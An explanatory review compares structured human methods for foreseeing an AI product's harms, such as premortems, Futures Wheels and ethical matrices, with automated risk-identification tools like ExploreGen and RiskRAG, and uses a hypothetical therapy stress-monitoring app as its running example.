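# Human ethical foresight and automated detection of the risks of AI systems

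## What it means to foresee the harms of an AI system

Ethical foresight about artificial intelligence (AI) means asking, before a system is released, what harm it could do, how, and to whom. People have long done this with structured methods such as scenario exercises, expert panels and workshops. Language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do a version of it by turning a short description of a product into a list of risks. Researchers disagree about how far such a list can substitute for human thought. The disagreement matters most in fields like healthcare and hiring, where a design mistake can deprive someone of treatment or a job.

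### Harm, risk and the people affected

A harm is a setback to the interests of a person, group or society that an AI system causes or contributes to. The definition includes contributing because software rarely injures anyone alone; usually someone acts on its output, or fails to act. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025), in *Ethical Risk for AI*, also separate harms from wrongs. A driver who speeds recklessly through a town and hits nobody has done wrong, though arguably no harm. Looking only for harms can therefore miss things people reasonably object to, such as a company letting software make a judgement that they think a human owes them.

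A risk is a possible harm considered together with its likelihood and severity. The European Union's AI Act defines the word similarly. For example, the OECD explainer *Name it to tame it* notes that the risk of an explosion at a chemical plant is greater if the plant is in a densely populated area. Safety engineers use the word "hazard" for a condition that can lead to harm. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) gives the example of a language model whose text encodes bias against some groups. This bias is a hazard, and it becomes a risk once someone grades its severity and likelihood.

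*Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) distinguishes "identification", which is uncovering potential harms, from "assessment", which is quantifying them. Assessors can quantify only the harms that someone has already identified. According to the same paper, current assessment practice focuses on likelihood and severity and rarely treats novelty or diversity of perspective as a goal.

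Affected people are those who bear a system's consequences, whether or not they use it or have a say in it. Douglas and colleagues sort the people around a system by whether they decide about a risk, benefit from it or face it. One person can do all three, but often the person who faces the risk had no part in the decision. A job applicant, for example, may neither choose nor ever see the software that ranks her application. *ECHO*, a framework for anticipating harm (Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali), calls such people passive stakeholders and includes vulnerable groups and local communities among them.

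An impact assessment is a documented review of a system's possible effects, usually made before release. It sometimes involves foresight, but people can also complete one without forecasting anything. Floridi and Strait (2020), in *Ethical Foresight Analysis*, point out that organisations often use these assessments as checklists to compare a product with standards that they or a regulator have already agreed.

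### Foreseeing, measuring and recording

People can try to foresee the harms of a system that exists only as a paragraph in a planning document, but they can't measure those harms until the system runs. For example, researchers who tested automatic speech recognition found word error rates of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. These results are firmer evidence than any foresight workshop can produce, but the researchers had to suspect a difference between groups before they could look for one.

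Recording harms comes later still. The OECD proposes the term "AI incident" for an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm, and "AI hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Engineers use "hazard" more broadly, to cover standing conditions as well as events. The OECD also runs a monitor that collects incidents from public sources. Such records come too late for the person harmed, but they help people foresee trouble in the next system of the same type. They include only the harms that someone noticed, connected to the software and made public.

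### The Collingridge dilemma

The standard argument for trying to foresee a technology's harms, instead of waiting to measure them, comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology. His 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* described what people now call the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, its makers can change it easily, but nobody knows enough about its social effects to justify the change. Later the effects are plain, but by then "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Businesses have invested in the technology and users have built habits around it, so both have reasons to resist change.

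The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. For a single product, *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition of Values and Harms* (2026) argues that designers have the most leverage while the product is still an idea, which is also when they have the least structured support.

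Collingridge proposed remedies for his dilemma, including keeping several technical options open, preferring designs that tolerate error and managing how deeply a technology becomes entrenched. Genus and Stirling complain that many authors cite the dilemma but skip these remedies, which keep it possible to correct a mistake that nobody foresaw. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) instead tries to predict, as early as possible, the different futures a technology might bring.

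There is also reason to doubt that people always know so little at the start. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a *UCLA Law Review* article that deals mainly with environmental and safety hazards, observes that a new technology can cause harm in a familiar way. A new factory process still emits known pollutants, and regulators have managed risks of that kind fairly well. They have struggled where the mechanism is new, where the risk depends heavily on how people respond to the technology, or where its capabilities are diffuse and ill-defined. AI systems pose both kinds of risk. Anyone who knows the speech-recognition figures can expect trouble from a new voice-analysis product before any code is written, but it is much harder to predict how its users will behave after six months.

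### Where ethical foresight came from

The methods for foreseeing the harms of AI are older than the AI industry. Floridi and Strait trace them to the foresight analysis of the 1950s, which governments and businesses used for planning, often by questioning experts over several rounds. In the 1960s, American practitioners took up technology assessment to study the effects of particular inventions on industry, the environment and society. Researchers in the social study of science added the observation that users find purposes for inventions that their makers did not have in mind. For example, people at first expected the telephone to be used mainly for broadcasting music.

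A lesson like this makes confident prediction look unwise, and later approaches relied on it less. Anticipatory governance, which Tantalaki and colleagues take from the work of David Guston, encourages people to explore plausible effects early without claiming to know which will occur. Floridi and Strait use "ethical foresight analysis" to mean strategies that try to anticipate the ethical issues a new technology may raise, and they survey six methods. They find that uncertainty is especially high during research and development, when a product's functions are still unsettled. They say successful methods forecast small, local moral changes more reliably than slow shifts in a society's principles. They recommend foresight as only one tool within an ethical review.

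The record of older methods is a reason for modest expectations of human foresight, which can become mechanical even without automation. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that formal technology assessment and environmental impact assessment rarely achieved their aim of informing collective decisions in advance. They came to address easier questions or became mere procedural requirements.

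### A common list of harms

Comparing two ways of finding harms requires a way to sort the harms each one finds. A fixed list of categories for doing this is called a harm taxonomy. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022) developed one that several researchers have adopted, in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*. They reviewed 172 articles and frameworks, mostly from computing research, coded each description of harm, and grouped the results into five families with 20 sub-types.

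| Family | What goes wrong | Sub-types | An example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representational | A system reproduces unjust beliefs about social groups | Stereotyping, demeaning, erasing or alienating groups; denying people the chance to identify themselves; treating social categories as natural and fixed | A search for "unprofessional hairstyles" returns a disproportionate number of images of Black women |
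| Allocative | A system withholds information, opportunities or resources | Opportunity loss; economic loss | Recruitment software ranks men's résumés above those of other applicants |
| Quality-of-service | A system works worse for some groups than for others | Alienation; increased labour; loss of service or benefit | People change how they speak so that a voice assistant will understand them |
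| Interpersonal | A system damages relations between people, or a person's sense of self and control | Loss of agency; technology-facilitated violence; diminished health and well-being; privacy violations | A man uses a car's phone app to interfere with the vehicle of a woman who has left him |
| Societal | A system damages institutions, culture, shared knowledge, the economy or the environment | Information, cultural, political and civic, macro socio-economic, and environmental harms | Automated accounts create a false impression of mass agreement and sway votes |

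One event can belong to several families. Shelby and colleagues also acknowledge that the list draws mainly on publications in English, which favour Western perspectives, and leaves out much of what community campaigners have said about technology. It can also limit what its users imagine, because a reader given 20 headings may stop looking for harms outside them. They warn against treating the list as final, or as the sole measure of how much harm a system may do.

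That last warning applies to experiments that use the taxonomy to count types of harm. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts people's answers into 17 of the sub-types, with no category for environmental harms, macro socio-economic harms or the denial of self-identification. Answers that fall into many sub-types are evidence of a method's coverage, meaning how much of the range of relevant harms it brings up. They are much weaker evidence that any one of those harms is likely or serious.

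### A stress monitor in a therapy session

Suppose a company plans a phone app for remote therapy. During a video session, the app analyses the patient's voice and face and shows the therapist a stress score between 0 and 10. The app is hypothetical, but it resembles tools in the simulated therapy sessions that Zhao and colleagues produced with language models. In one session, a tool called MoodCapture gives a student a score of 0.2 out of 10 because of a relaxed brow and a slight smile. The therapist moves on to tips for managing a thesis. The student, who is in crisis, later leaves therapy feeling unseen.

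The harm starts well before that session, when the company's developers collect recordings of people under stress. They use what they can get, mostly from a few cultures in which distressed people tend to sound and look distressed. Tantalaki and colleagues call this representation bias, meaning that the data do not capture the diversity of the population. The design has a second weakness, because a face and a tone of voice are only proxies for what someone feels. If the developers then test the app on recordings from the same sources, it will do well, and the results will give nobody reason to worry.

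A patient who is thinking about suicide joins a session. She grew up learning to keep her voice level and to smile at professionals. The app has almost no examples of distress that looks like hers, so it gives her a low score. Her therapist has stopped questioning the score because it has matched his own impressions for weeks. Accepting AI output without the checking it needs is called overreliance. He spends the session on her sleep routine, and she does not book another.

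Under the taxonomy, this single failure is a quality-of-service harm because the app works worse for one group. It is also an interpersonal harm because her health suffers, and arguably a representational harm because people like her are missing from the data. The failure becomes harder to prevent as the project advances, much as Collingridge would have expected. At the planning stage, the company can prevent it by choosing whose voices to record, or by deciding not to show therapists a number at all. After launch, the company has to gather new data, retrain and retest the app, and break a habit its customers have formed.

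The case might never appear in an incident database, because the therapist does not know that he missed anything, and a patient who stops coming looks like any other patient who stops coming. The knowledge needed to foresee the harm existed beforehand, but it was spread among different people, and a person or an automated system had to combine it. The developers knew where their recordings came from, therapists could have described how a reassuring number changes a conversation, and people from the patient's community could have explained how they hide distress.

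### Who should do the foreseeing

Advocates of structured human foresight want people to foresee harms by following a set procedure, whether or not the people affected take part. Advocates of automated risk identification want software to produce or rank the risks, with people at most checking the result. Advocates of AI-prompted reflection want software to supply a story or a question that prompts people to reason about harms themselves. Zhao and colleagues favor this last approach and worry that automatic detection "can reduce human engagement in understanding how harms arise and who they affect".

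The camps disagree on four questions. The first is which approach identifies risks better, including whether a workshop or a language model would be more likely to come up with the case of the patient who smiles. The second is how automation affects people's own reflection, since a designer who reads "cultural bias" on a generated list may not understand it well enough to change the recordings. The third is whose account of harm counts when developers, therapists and patients would each describe the failure differently. The fourth is how much time and money a company can spend on foresight before a launch, and who is responsible for a harm that was missing from the list.

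## The case for structured human foresight

People who favour structured human foresight treat foreseeing harm as a moral and practical judgement. They want the people who will build a system, use it or live with its effects to make that judgement, partly because they doubt software can. They also expect people who work out a harm for themselves to understand the system better and to feel responsible for what happens next.

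### Judgement, understanding and ownership

In an article on why emotions and art matter when people assess AI's ethical risks, Danielsen and Roeser (2025) trace human values to human needs. People need relationships, for example, so they value trust and feel uneasy around someone who seems untrustworthy. On this account, an emotion is a sign that something important is at stake. Danielsen and Roeser conclude that AI systems cannot reason according to human values because they have no such needs. The two also object to the usual way of managing risk, which multiplies the probability of a bad outcome by its size and weighs the result against the benefits. That calculation contains value judgements, such as how to put a price on a life, but risk managers typically present it as neutral.

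This argument is stronger for judging harms than for finding them. A program without feelings can still list a risk such as "may misread patients from some cultures", and a person can then decide how much it matters.

One practical argument for human foresight is that people learn by doing it. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, ran workshops in which small teams listed the effects of AI products. They argue that a team comes to understand consequences by generating the ideas itself, and that deliberation builds the safety culture an organisation needs. They also noticed that the risks people thought of were more systemic and longer-term than those from an AI assistant, which mostly concerned what the model could do. They would still let AI group notes and check facts while people do the early thinking. Their questionnaires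 covered feelings such as control, anxiety and confidence, but did not test whether anyone understood the product better, so the claim about understanding rests mostly on argument.

There is a little more evidence on ownership. In *Implementing AI Ethics in Practice*, Vakkuri and Kemell (2019) found that developers who had to use RESOLVEDD, a decision procedure from business ethics, still considered ethics in their projects and showed more responsibility. This does not show whether their software harmed fewer people.

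People responsible for safety can also achieve little without power. Cecely Richard-Carvajal, who works on technology and human rights at the consultancy Article One, recommends safety processes strong enough to stop a launch when the risks to people outweigh the commercial incentives (Runyon, *Human layer of AI*).

### Why people need a procedure

Groups tend to do badly when a company simply asks its staff what might go wrong. Govers and colleagues point to two well-known problems with open brainstorming. While one person talks, the others wait and lose their ideas, which psychologists call production blocking. People also keep quiet when they expect others to judge them.

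Believing in a product makes it even harder to foresee its harms. Diefenbach, Stoll and Ullrich (2025), in *Critical Foresight of Human-Computer Interaction*, reviewed 40 methods for anticipating the bad effects of technology. They note that designers need optimism to invent anything, and that criticising your own idea goes against a natural tendency to protect your self-worth. Teams look for information that confirms what they already think, and reassure one another.

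Developers may also think only of the customer. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (2020) gives the example of search systems, which affect what users see about other people. Someone whose old arrest record comes up first may be harmed even if they have never used the search engine. The paper calls for interdisciplinary teams and for tools that help them anticipate such effects.

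### The premortem

In a premortem, a team assumes that its project has already failed. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method among managers, and *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) sets out the steps. After the team hears the plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone then spends a few minutes alone writing down every reason they can think of for the failure. Starting with the project manager, each person in turn reads out one reason until the group has recorded them all. Afterwards, the manager looks through the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

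In a premortem, writing alone avoids production blocking, and imagining that the plan has failed lets people criticize it bluntly. Klein describes a session about software for planning military air campaigns. One team member, who had sat silently through a long kickoff meeting, pointed out in the premortem that an algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The algorithm's developers already had a shortcut, which they had been reluctant to mention.

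So the method is good at bringing out what a participant already suspects. For the stress monitor, the leader might say that the company has withdrawn the app because therapists who relied on it missed several patients in crisis. An engineer who had private doubts about the recordings now has a reason to write them down.

Klein's examples all involve projects that fail the organisation running them, but a harmful product can be a commercial success. If the leader announces only that "the app has failed", the team may list problems with pricing and sales. For the team to find harms, the leader has to define the failure as harm to someone.

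### The Futures Wheel

The Futures Wheel is a method for mapping the consequences of a change. A group writes the change in the middle of a large sheet and asks what would happen next. The answers form the first ring. The group then asks the same question about each answer to form a second ring, and does so again for a third. In the version that Govers and colleagues used, the change in the middle is that an AI product has become mainstream. The group adds a consequence only if everyone agrees it is plausible. Finally, the group colours each entry as positive, negative or neutral and proposes a remedy for each negative one.

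Almost anyone can take part. Govers and colleagues used groups of four to seven people with mixed backgrounds. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation*, which has AI agents brainstorm in a similar way, reports that earlier researchers used the wheel with over 250 participants in six countries. *Speculating the Impacts of Mediated Social Touch Technology* (2026), a study of devices that transmit touch over a distance, used a related method called Future Ripples. Participants start with small signs of change in the present and turn them into a "what if" question. They then trace the direct and indirect consequences and look for ways to reach the futures they want or avoid the ones they don't.

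A small wheel for the stress monitor might have "Most remote therapists use the app" in the middle. The table shows three chains leading outwards from there.

| First ring | Second ring | Third ring |
|---|---|---|
| Therapists check the score before deciding what to ask | They ask fewer open questions when the score is low | New therapists get little practice at noticing distress, so clinics can't easily give up the app |
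| Patients learn that software is scoring their faces | Some exaggerate their distress so that the therapist will take them seriously | Recordings of exaggerated distress go into the next version's training data, and the scores get worse |
| Clinics keep the scores on file | Insurers ask for the scores before paying for more sessions | Patients with low scores lose their treatment |

The third ring contains harms that nobody would find by inspecting the app. An insurer that stops paying is using the app for a purpose its makers may never have considered, and the patient would lose treatment even if the score were fairly accurate. The method is good at finding indirect and delayed harms like these, including systemic risks, whose effects spread through institutions or society.

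Requiring everyone to agree keeps out silly ideas, but it also gives each participant a veto. If one participant knows that people in her community smile when they are in distress, and the others find this hard to believe, the most important entry may be left off the sheet.

### The ethical matrix

An ethical matrix is a grid with a row for each group of people whom a system affects. Ben Mepham proposed it for questions in bioethics, such as the use of new technologies in food and farming. *A Methodology for Ethics-by-Design AI Systems* (2020) explains that the columns in his version are ethical principles such as well-being, autonomy and justice. Each cell states the main thing that the principle requires for that group. Data scientists have adapted the grid so that the columns are problems in the system's design and each cell describes how that problem affects that group. Tantalaki and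 colleagues draw on this work in their ECHO framework.

Ethicists and officials may fill in the matrix, or representatives of each group may do so at a workshop. The result is a one-page overview of who bears which problem. Here is a matrix with two rows and three columns for the stress monitor.

| | The recordings come from a few cultures | Face and voice stand in for feelings | The therapist sees a single number |
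|---|---|---|---|
| **Patient who hides distress** | The app has few examples of people like her, so it scores her as calm | Her habit of smiling counts as evidence that she is well | She can't see or challenge the score that shapes her session |
| **Therapist** | He doesn't know which patients the score is wrong about | He may doubt what a patient tells him when the score disagrees | A shaky score looks as firm as a reliable one, and he takes the blame if he trusts it |

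Unlike the wheel, the grid shows that the patient has no way to contest her score and that the therapist is blamed for an error he could not have detected. The grid also lists each harm under a design choice, so the company can see what to change. It could collect new recordings to address the first column, or show a range instead of a number to address the third. The wheel helps much less with this, because engineers can't change an insurer's policy by adjusting the app.

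But the grid has nothing about insurers, because nobody gave them a row. It also doesn't account for time, so it misses harms that take years to develop. The therapist has a row, for example, but it doesn't include the risk that new therapists will never learn to notice distress.

The results depend heavily on the choice of headings. *A Methodology for Ethics-by-Design AI Systems* identifies the choice of values as one of the main difficulties of the original form. If "autonomy" were a column, someone would probably ask whether the patient agreed to have her face analysed at all, but none of the design problems above prompts that question. Also, people can add a column only for a design problem they already know about, so the method is better for working out who suffers from a known weakness than for discovering a new one.

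Choosing the rows is no easier. The same paper notes that in AI the word "stakeholders" refers especially to researchers, developers, manufacturers, providers, policymakers and users. A company that used this list for its rows would include the therapist, who uses the app, and could easily leave out the patient.

### Fiction, games and written scenarios

Some harms are easier to notice in a story than in a grid. In design fiction, someone, usually a designer or researcher, writes a story or makes a mock product from an imagined future to see how a technology might fit into people's lives. Diefenbach and colleagues list many varieties. In Black Mirror brainstorming, named after a dystopian television series, a team imagines its product at its worst. In other methods, actors play out the future scene, or designers think like someone who wants to abuse the product.

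According to Runyon, Richard-Carvajal uses that last approach with clients, having people role-play "bad actor personas" to imagine misuse. Her example of what companies need to anticipate is the misuse of Bluetooth trackers, which were sold for finding lost keys and bags. Stalkers soon began hiding them in women's handbags to follow the women home.

In *Judgment Call*, a card game that Stephanie Ballard, Karen Chappell and Kristen Kennedy presented in 2019, players write imaginary reviews of a product from the point of view of the people it affects. Govers and colleagues describe reviews of both good and bad experiences, such as a one-star rating over a breach of privacy. A product team can play the game without outside help and then debate the reviews. For the stress monitor, a player might have to write as a patient: "One star. It told my therapist I was fine." The game is good at finding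 harms that people would notice and complain about, but it is less suited to harms that go unnoticed, and this patient may not know that the app scored her at all.

Participatory scenario writing brings in people from outside the company. Kimon Kieslich, Natali Helberger and Nicholas Diakopoulos have developed a version intended to improve assessments of systemic risk. They ask people to write a short story about how an AI technology could affect life in the near future, then analyse the stories for harms. A bus driver whose employer pays for her therapy might write about keeping her face still for an hour because she fears that her manager will see the scores. Stories like this can show how a harm would affect a person's everyday work and relationships. How often a harm appears in the stories helps show what worries people, but it is a poor way to estimate how likely the harm is.

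### Evidence that structure helps

Most of the experiments concern the premortem, and the best-known result is weaker than its reputation suggests. According to *The premortem*, an overview of the research, a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people gave about 30% more reasons when they imagined an outcome as certain rather than possible. The researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good. Klein cites the study for a stronger claim, that imagining an event as having already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%".

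Later experiments often measured confidence. In 2010, Beth Veinott and colleagues asked 178 university students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, using one of five approaches. The premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. In *Premortem* (2020), Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott gave 53 students a university's plan for handling a security breach, and again those who imagined failure lost more confidence than the others. In a second experiment with 43 students, groups and individuals did not differ significantly. Losing confidence in a bad plan is useful, but we can't tell from these results whether the students found the plans' real faults.

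One experiment came closer to testing that. According to *The premortem*, Gallop and colleagues (2016) recruited 101 experienced programme managers and engineers and randomly assigned them to teams of four to six. Each team learned either the premortem or ordinary brainstorming, then had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. The plan came from a historical case, so the researchers knew what had gone wrong. A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found significantly more risks that were both creative and plausible, and they were better at identifying the disasters the original planners had missed. *How to Catch a Black Swan*, a thesis on the same comparison, reports that the premortem was superior in three of its hypothesis tests.

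This is the best evidence for the method because it compares predictions with a real outcome. But a torpedo fuse is very different from a therapy app. Engineers know a lot about how fuses fail and may know much less about how patients hide distress.

A premortem may also lead people to blame causes outside their control. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports three studies and a pilot in which a total of 2,345 people predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Imagining failure made people less overconfident, but also more likely to blame things like bad luck or the weather, and they did no more than other participants to improve their results. These were individuals thinking about their own performance, so a product team might behave differently. If it doesn't, the makers of the stress monitor could blame careless therapists after a premortem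 and leave their recordings as they are.

Few trials have tested structured foresight methods on AI products. Govers and colleagues used a chatbot companion to compare the Futures Wheel and empathy mapping with unstructured brainstorming. In empathy mapping, a team fills in what a particular person would see, say, do, hear, think and feel. Five raters with experience of AI scored each idea for qualities such as plausibility and severity. The researchers report a "clear advantage" for the structured methods, but their main results table compares teams with and without AI assistance, so it does not show how large that advantage was. The whole evaluation had ten workshops and 54 people, spread over several combinations of method, product and AI help, so one talkative or well-informed group could have considerably affected the results.

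A written guide on its own may not help people foresee harms. *Farsight* (2024) compared an AI tool for imagining harms with a written guide. Participants who used the guide named slightly fewer harms afterwards than before, by an average of 0.14. Perhaps people need discussion, or the discipline of going through the steps together, more than they need instructions.

Much of the remaining support consists of what users say about their own methods. EFCOG, a group of contractors to the US Department of Energy, recommends the premortem as a best practice after almost eight years of use. Its team concluded that the technique brings out risks "far more efficiently" than others, but based this on members' experience rather than a controlled comparison. Runyon's article supports bad actor personas with a practitioner's recommendation. Participants in Govers and colleagues' workshops reported feeling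 more confident or less anxious, but a team can feel that way and still miss an important harm.

### The limits of human foresight

Critics can object that the problem is human judgement itself, and that structured exercises won't fix it. People give less weight to the distant future than to next month's launch. They neglect disasters that are rare or that they have never seen. They also misread feedback, especially when an effect arrives late or influences its own cause. The therapist in the earlier example trusts the score because it has agreed with his impressions for weeks. By then the score may be shaping those impressions, so the agreement is weak evidence that the score is accurate. Experts make such errors too, and Diefenbach and colleagues cite research finding that they are over-optimistic when they assess technologies in their own field.

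Defenders reply that the procedures exist because people have these weaknesses. The Futures Wheel makes a group look past the immediate effects, where it would normally stop. In a premortem, the group assumes that a rare disaster has already happened, so nobody can dismiss it as too unlikely to discuss. Diefenbach and colleagues found that all 40 methods they reviewed had some way of countering bias. In 29 of them, participants deliberately consider opposing views. The researchers suggest combining several of these techniques, and recommend focusing on bad outcomes when the aim is prevention. In their own proposal, the Cassandra method, a team uses cards and a coloured diagram to look for a product's neglected side effects.

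This reply has some experimental support for rare disasters, since the premortem teams did better at spotting what the torpedo's planners had missed. There is much less evidence for the distant future. Govers and colleagues held their workshops in the summer of 2025, and it will be years before anyone can say whether the consequences predicted in the third ring were right.

Feedback is the hardest of the three because a Futures Wheel spreads outwards from the centre and feedback returns to it. In the stress monitor's wheel, exaggerated distress ends up in the training data and changes the app at the centre, but the procedure has no step for drawing an arrow back to the app.

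A frightening story can also make a remote possibility feel likely. Diefenbach and colleagues therefore advise groups to rate plausibility, probability and severity in a separate step after the imaginative stage. They suggest borrowing from the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and revise their views after seeing a summary of everyone's answers. Anonymity makes it easier for junior employees to disagree with their managers.

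### The cost, and who gets an invitation

Workshops take time, especially participatory ones. Floridi and Strait credit technology assessment with offering the clearest way for different voices to be heard, but they warn that sustaining this takes significant resources and can radically slow a launch. Companies also worry that outsiders will leak their plans. If participants understand a technology in fundamentally different ways, the exercise can decline into groupthink.

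Methods vary widely in the resources they need. Diefenbach and colleagues rated ten of the methods in their review as low in resource requirements, twelve as medium and sixteen as high. The Futures Wheel and the ethical matrix are both in the low group, and the wheel needs little more than pen and paper. Govers and colleagues' sessions lasted an hour and three quarters. EFCOG's teams identified up to 60 risks, and worked out how to handle them, in about half a day. A company that is about to spend months building an app should be able to spare that time. Diefenbach and colleagues argue that a light method may be better than no assessment, because people won't use a method that takes too much effort.

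However, the low cost figures mostly describe sessions with people who are easy to recruit. Govers and colleagues recruited from universities and companies in Cambridge, Oxford and London. All participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and their average age was 31. These teams had plenty to say about a chatbot companion but ran out of ideas sooner when the product was a system for allocating donated kidneys. A transplant nurse or someone on the waiting list might have thought of more, but such people are harder to find and may be too busy or too ill to attend.

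The stress monitor has the same problem. A premortem among the app's developers would probably not reveal that some patients smile when they are desperate, unless one of the developers had done this or had treated people who did. To learn this, the company would have to find people who have been through therapy, pay them and make it safe for them to speak.

Floridi and Strait describe one way to reduce the expense. In a method called Designing by Debate, the organisers first survey the existing rules and solutions for a problem, then identify the people whom developers often ignore and bring them into intensive discussions. A company that can't afford the full process for every product can reuse decision trees from earlier rounds and consult a standing list of people it already knows. However, anyone the company overlooked the first time will still be missing from that list.

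## The case for automated risk identification

Many AI products are never reviewed in a workshop or with an ethical matrix. The case for automating the search for harms starts with these products. Its advocates usually compare their tools with no review at all, or with a paragraph copied from another project.

### Speed, neglect and memory

Magooda, Helyar and colleagues (2023), in *A Framework for Automated Measurement of Responsible AI Harms*, accept that people who check a system by hand may notice more nuance, but argue that only automated methods can keep pace with the spread of language models. Expert reviewers are also scarce. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a single risk model can take specialists up to a month of part-time work. The same project tried replacing human participants with a language model, prompting it to answer as each of five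 simulated cybersecurity experts and averaging the estimates.

The best evidence of neglect comes from model cards, in which developers describe a model's purpose and limits. For *RiskRAG*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected 461,181 cards from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2024. Only 14% had a section on risks or limitations, and 96% of those sections were exact copies of another card's, leaving 2,672 distinct sections, or about one for every 170 cards. Copying is sometimes reasonable because many models are small variations on an older one. Some companies also review risks without publishing the results. Still, in interviews for *ExploreGen* (Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2024), one developer said that for most colleagues risk was "more of an afterthought".

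Software can also search more records than any product team will read. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) puts the OECD's collection at over 17,000 incidents. A program can go through them all and apply the same definition of harm to every product, though its results can vary. When Magooda's team graded the same answer more than once, the grade sometimes changed, so they grade each answer several times and take the most common result.

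Most people who build these tools want only partial automation. Rao and colleagues intend their tool to assist developers. In *LITMUS*, Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues (2026) want software to gather the evidence for and against a risk, and people to make the value judgements.

The tools belong to four families.

| Family | Input | What the software does | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | A short description of a technology or product | A language model thinks up uses and labels or describes their risks | A list of uses and risks |
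| Retrieval | A product description and a store of past incidents or documented risks | A program finds the closest matches and a language model adapts them | A ranked list with sources |
| Testing | A working system and written definitions of harm | One model writes the inputs and another grades the answers | The share of answers that fail |
| Mining | Millions of public posts | A model picks out complaints about AI and sorts them | Categories of harm, with trends over time |

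Generation and retrieval can work from a planning document. Testing and mining need a product that already runs, so a company can use them to fix that product or plan the next one.

### Generating uses and risks from a description

ExploreGen starts from the name of a technology. Herdel and colleagues chose facial recognition and used GPT-4, which led the public rankings at the time. They gave the model a list of 46 areas of life, such as education, social media and farming, because without one a model mostly produces the best-known uses.

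For each use, GPT-4 fills in five fields: the area, the purpose, the capability, who runs the system and who is subject to it. In one example, schools track attendance by matching students' faces with a database. GPT-4 also labels each use as existing, upcoming or unlikely, and the program drops the unlikely ones. A second prompt supplies the text of the EU AI Act and tells GPT-4 to act as an experienced judge. GPT-4 then expands each use into a description of an imaginary system and classifies the system as prohibited, high risk, or limited or low risk, giving a reason and, where relevant, quoting the law.

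The output was a list of 138 uses, of which GPT-4 classed 10 as prohibited, 66 as high risk and 62 as limited or low risk. It had marked eight of the 138 as unlikely, including the use of facial recognition to detect plant diseases. Herdel and colleagues also compared the list with three million research papers and found 16 uses that none of the papers discussed, such as identifying illegal loggers and checking the identity of asylum seekers.

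A legal classification such as "high risk" does not describe the harm itself, for example what happens to an asylum seeker whose face the system matches with someone else's. AHA! and Farsight, which also use language models, go further and generate examples of harm to particular groups of people.

To evaluate the list, Herdel and colleagues first reviewed 97 articles, which mentioned 75 distinct uses of facial recognition. ExploreGen's list covered 96% of those uses under a loose matching rule. They then asked 25 practitioners (12 developers and 13 compliance experts) to judge the uses. Three compliance experts rated each use's legal class, and GPT-4's label matched the majority rating 94.5% of the time.

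The 94.5% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experts saw GPT-4's label and reasoning before they gave their own answer. Herdel and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may simply have accepted the label. The figure therefore shows how seldom a majority objected, and testing whether the labels were right would have required experts to classify the uses without seeing GPT-4's answers. The experts also agreed with one another only moderately, with a kappa of 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

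In the interviews, compliance experts found the list useful, since their job is to imagine how others might use a technology. Some developers did not see where it would fit into their work, because someone else has usually decided how the technology will be used before a project reaches them, and one felt overwhelmed by the number of entries. Nobody compared the list with one that a group of people could write in an afternoon.

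### Retrieving past incidents and documented risks

RiskRAG uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up relevant documents and a language model writes from them. The developer supplies a description of an AI model. The program converts the description, each of the 2,672 distinct model cards, and each of 649 incidents from the public AI Incident Database into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then picks the cards and incidents closest to the description, on the theory that similar models have similar weaknesses.

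GPT-4o rewrites the risks it finds into a standard form, such as "undermines user trust by providing inappropriate suggestions", and drops or adapts those that do not suit the new model. ExploreGen supplies four likely uses, and RiskRAG links each risk to the uses it could affect. RiskRAG ranks risks higher if they affect more uses or have already caused harm. This rule is rough, because a minor fault that affects every use could rank above a serious one that affects only therapy patients.

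To test the retrieval step, Rao and colleagues checked whether the program could reconstruct the risks listed on 215 popular model cards from the models' descriptions. With ten similar cards to draw on, the version they chose found 75% of the listed risks (its recall), and 20% of the risks it produced were listed (its precision). With fifteen, recall rose to 78% and precision fell to 15%.

Four out of five risks on the list matched nothing the developers had written. Rao and colleagues reply that even good cards leave a lot out. They read the results for the ten most downloaded models and judged most of the extra risks relevant. That is plausible, but they were evaluating their own tool. A much older technique that mostly counts words did about as well on both measures, which suggests that much of the value comes from collecting the cards.

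Rao and colleagues then ran two user studies. In the first, 50 developers compared a RiskRAG report with an ordinary model card while considering a model for a hiring chatbot. They rated the report's coverage of risks at 4.46 out of 5, compared with 3.40 for the card, and 74% preferred the report. In the second, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals chose between two models and explained their choices, once with each kind of document. Three of the researchers scored the explanations. Those written with RiskRAG scored higher in every group, but the difference among media professionals was not statistically significant.

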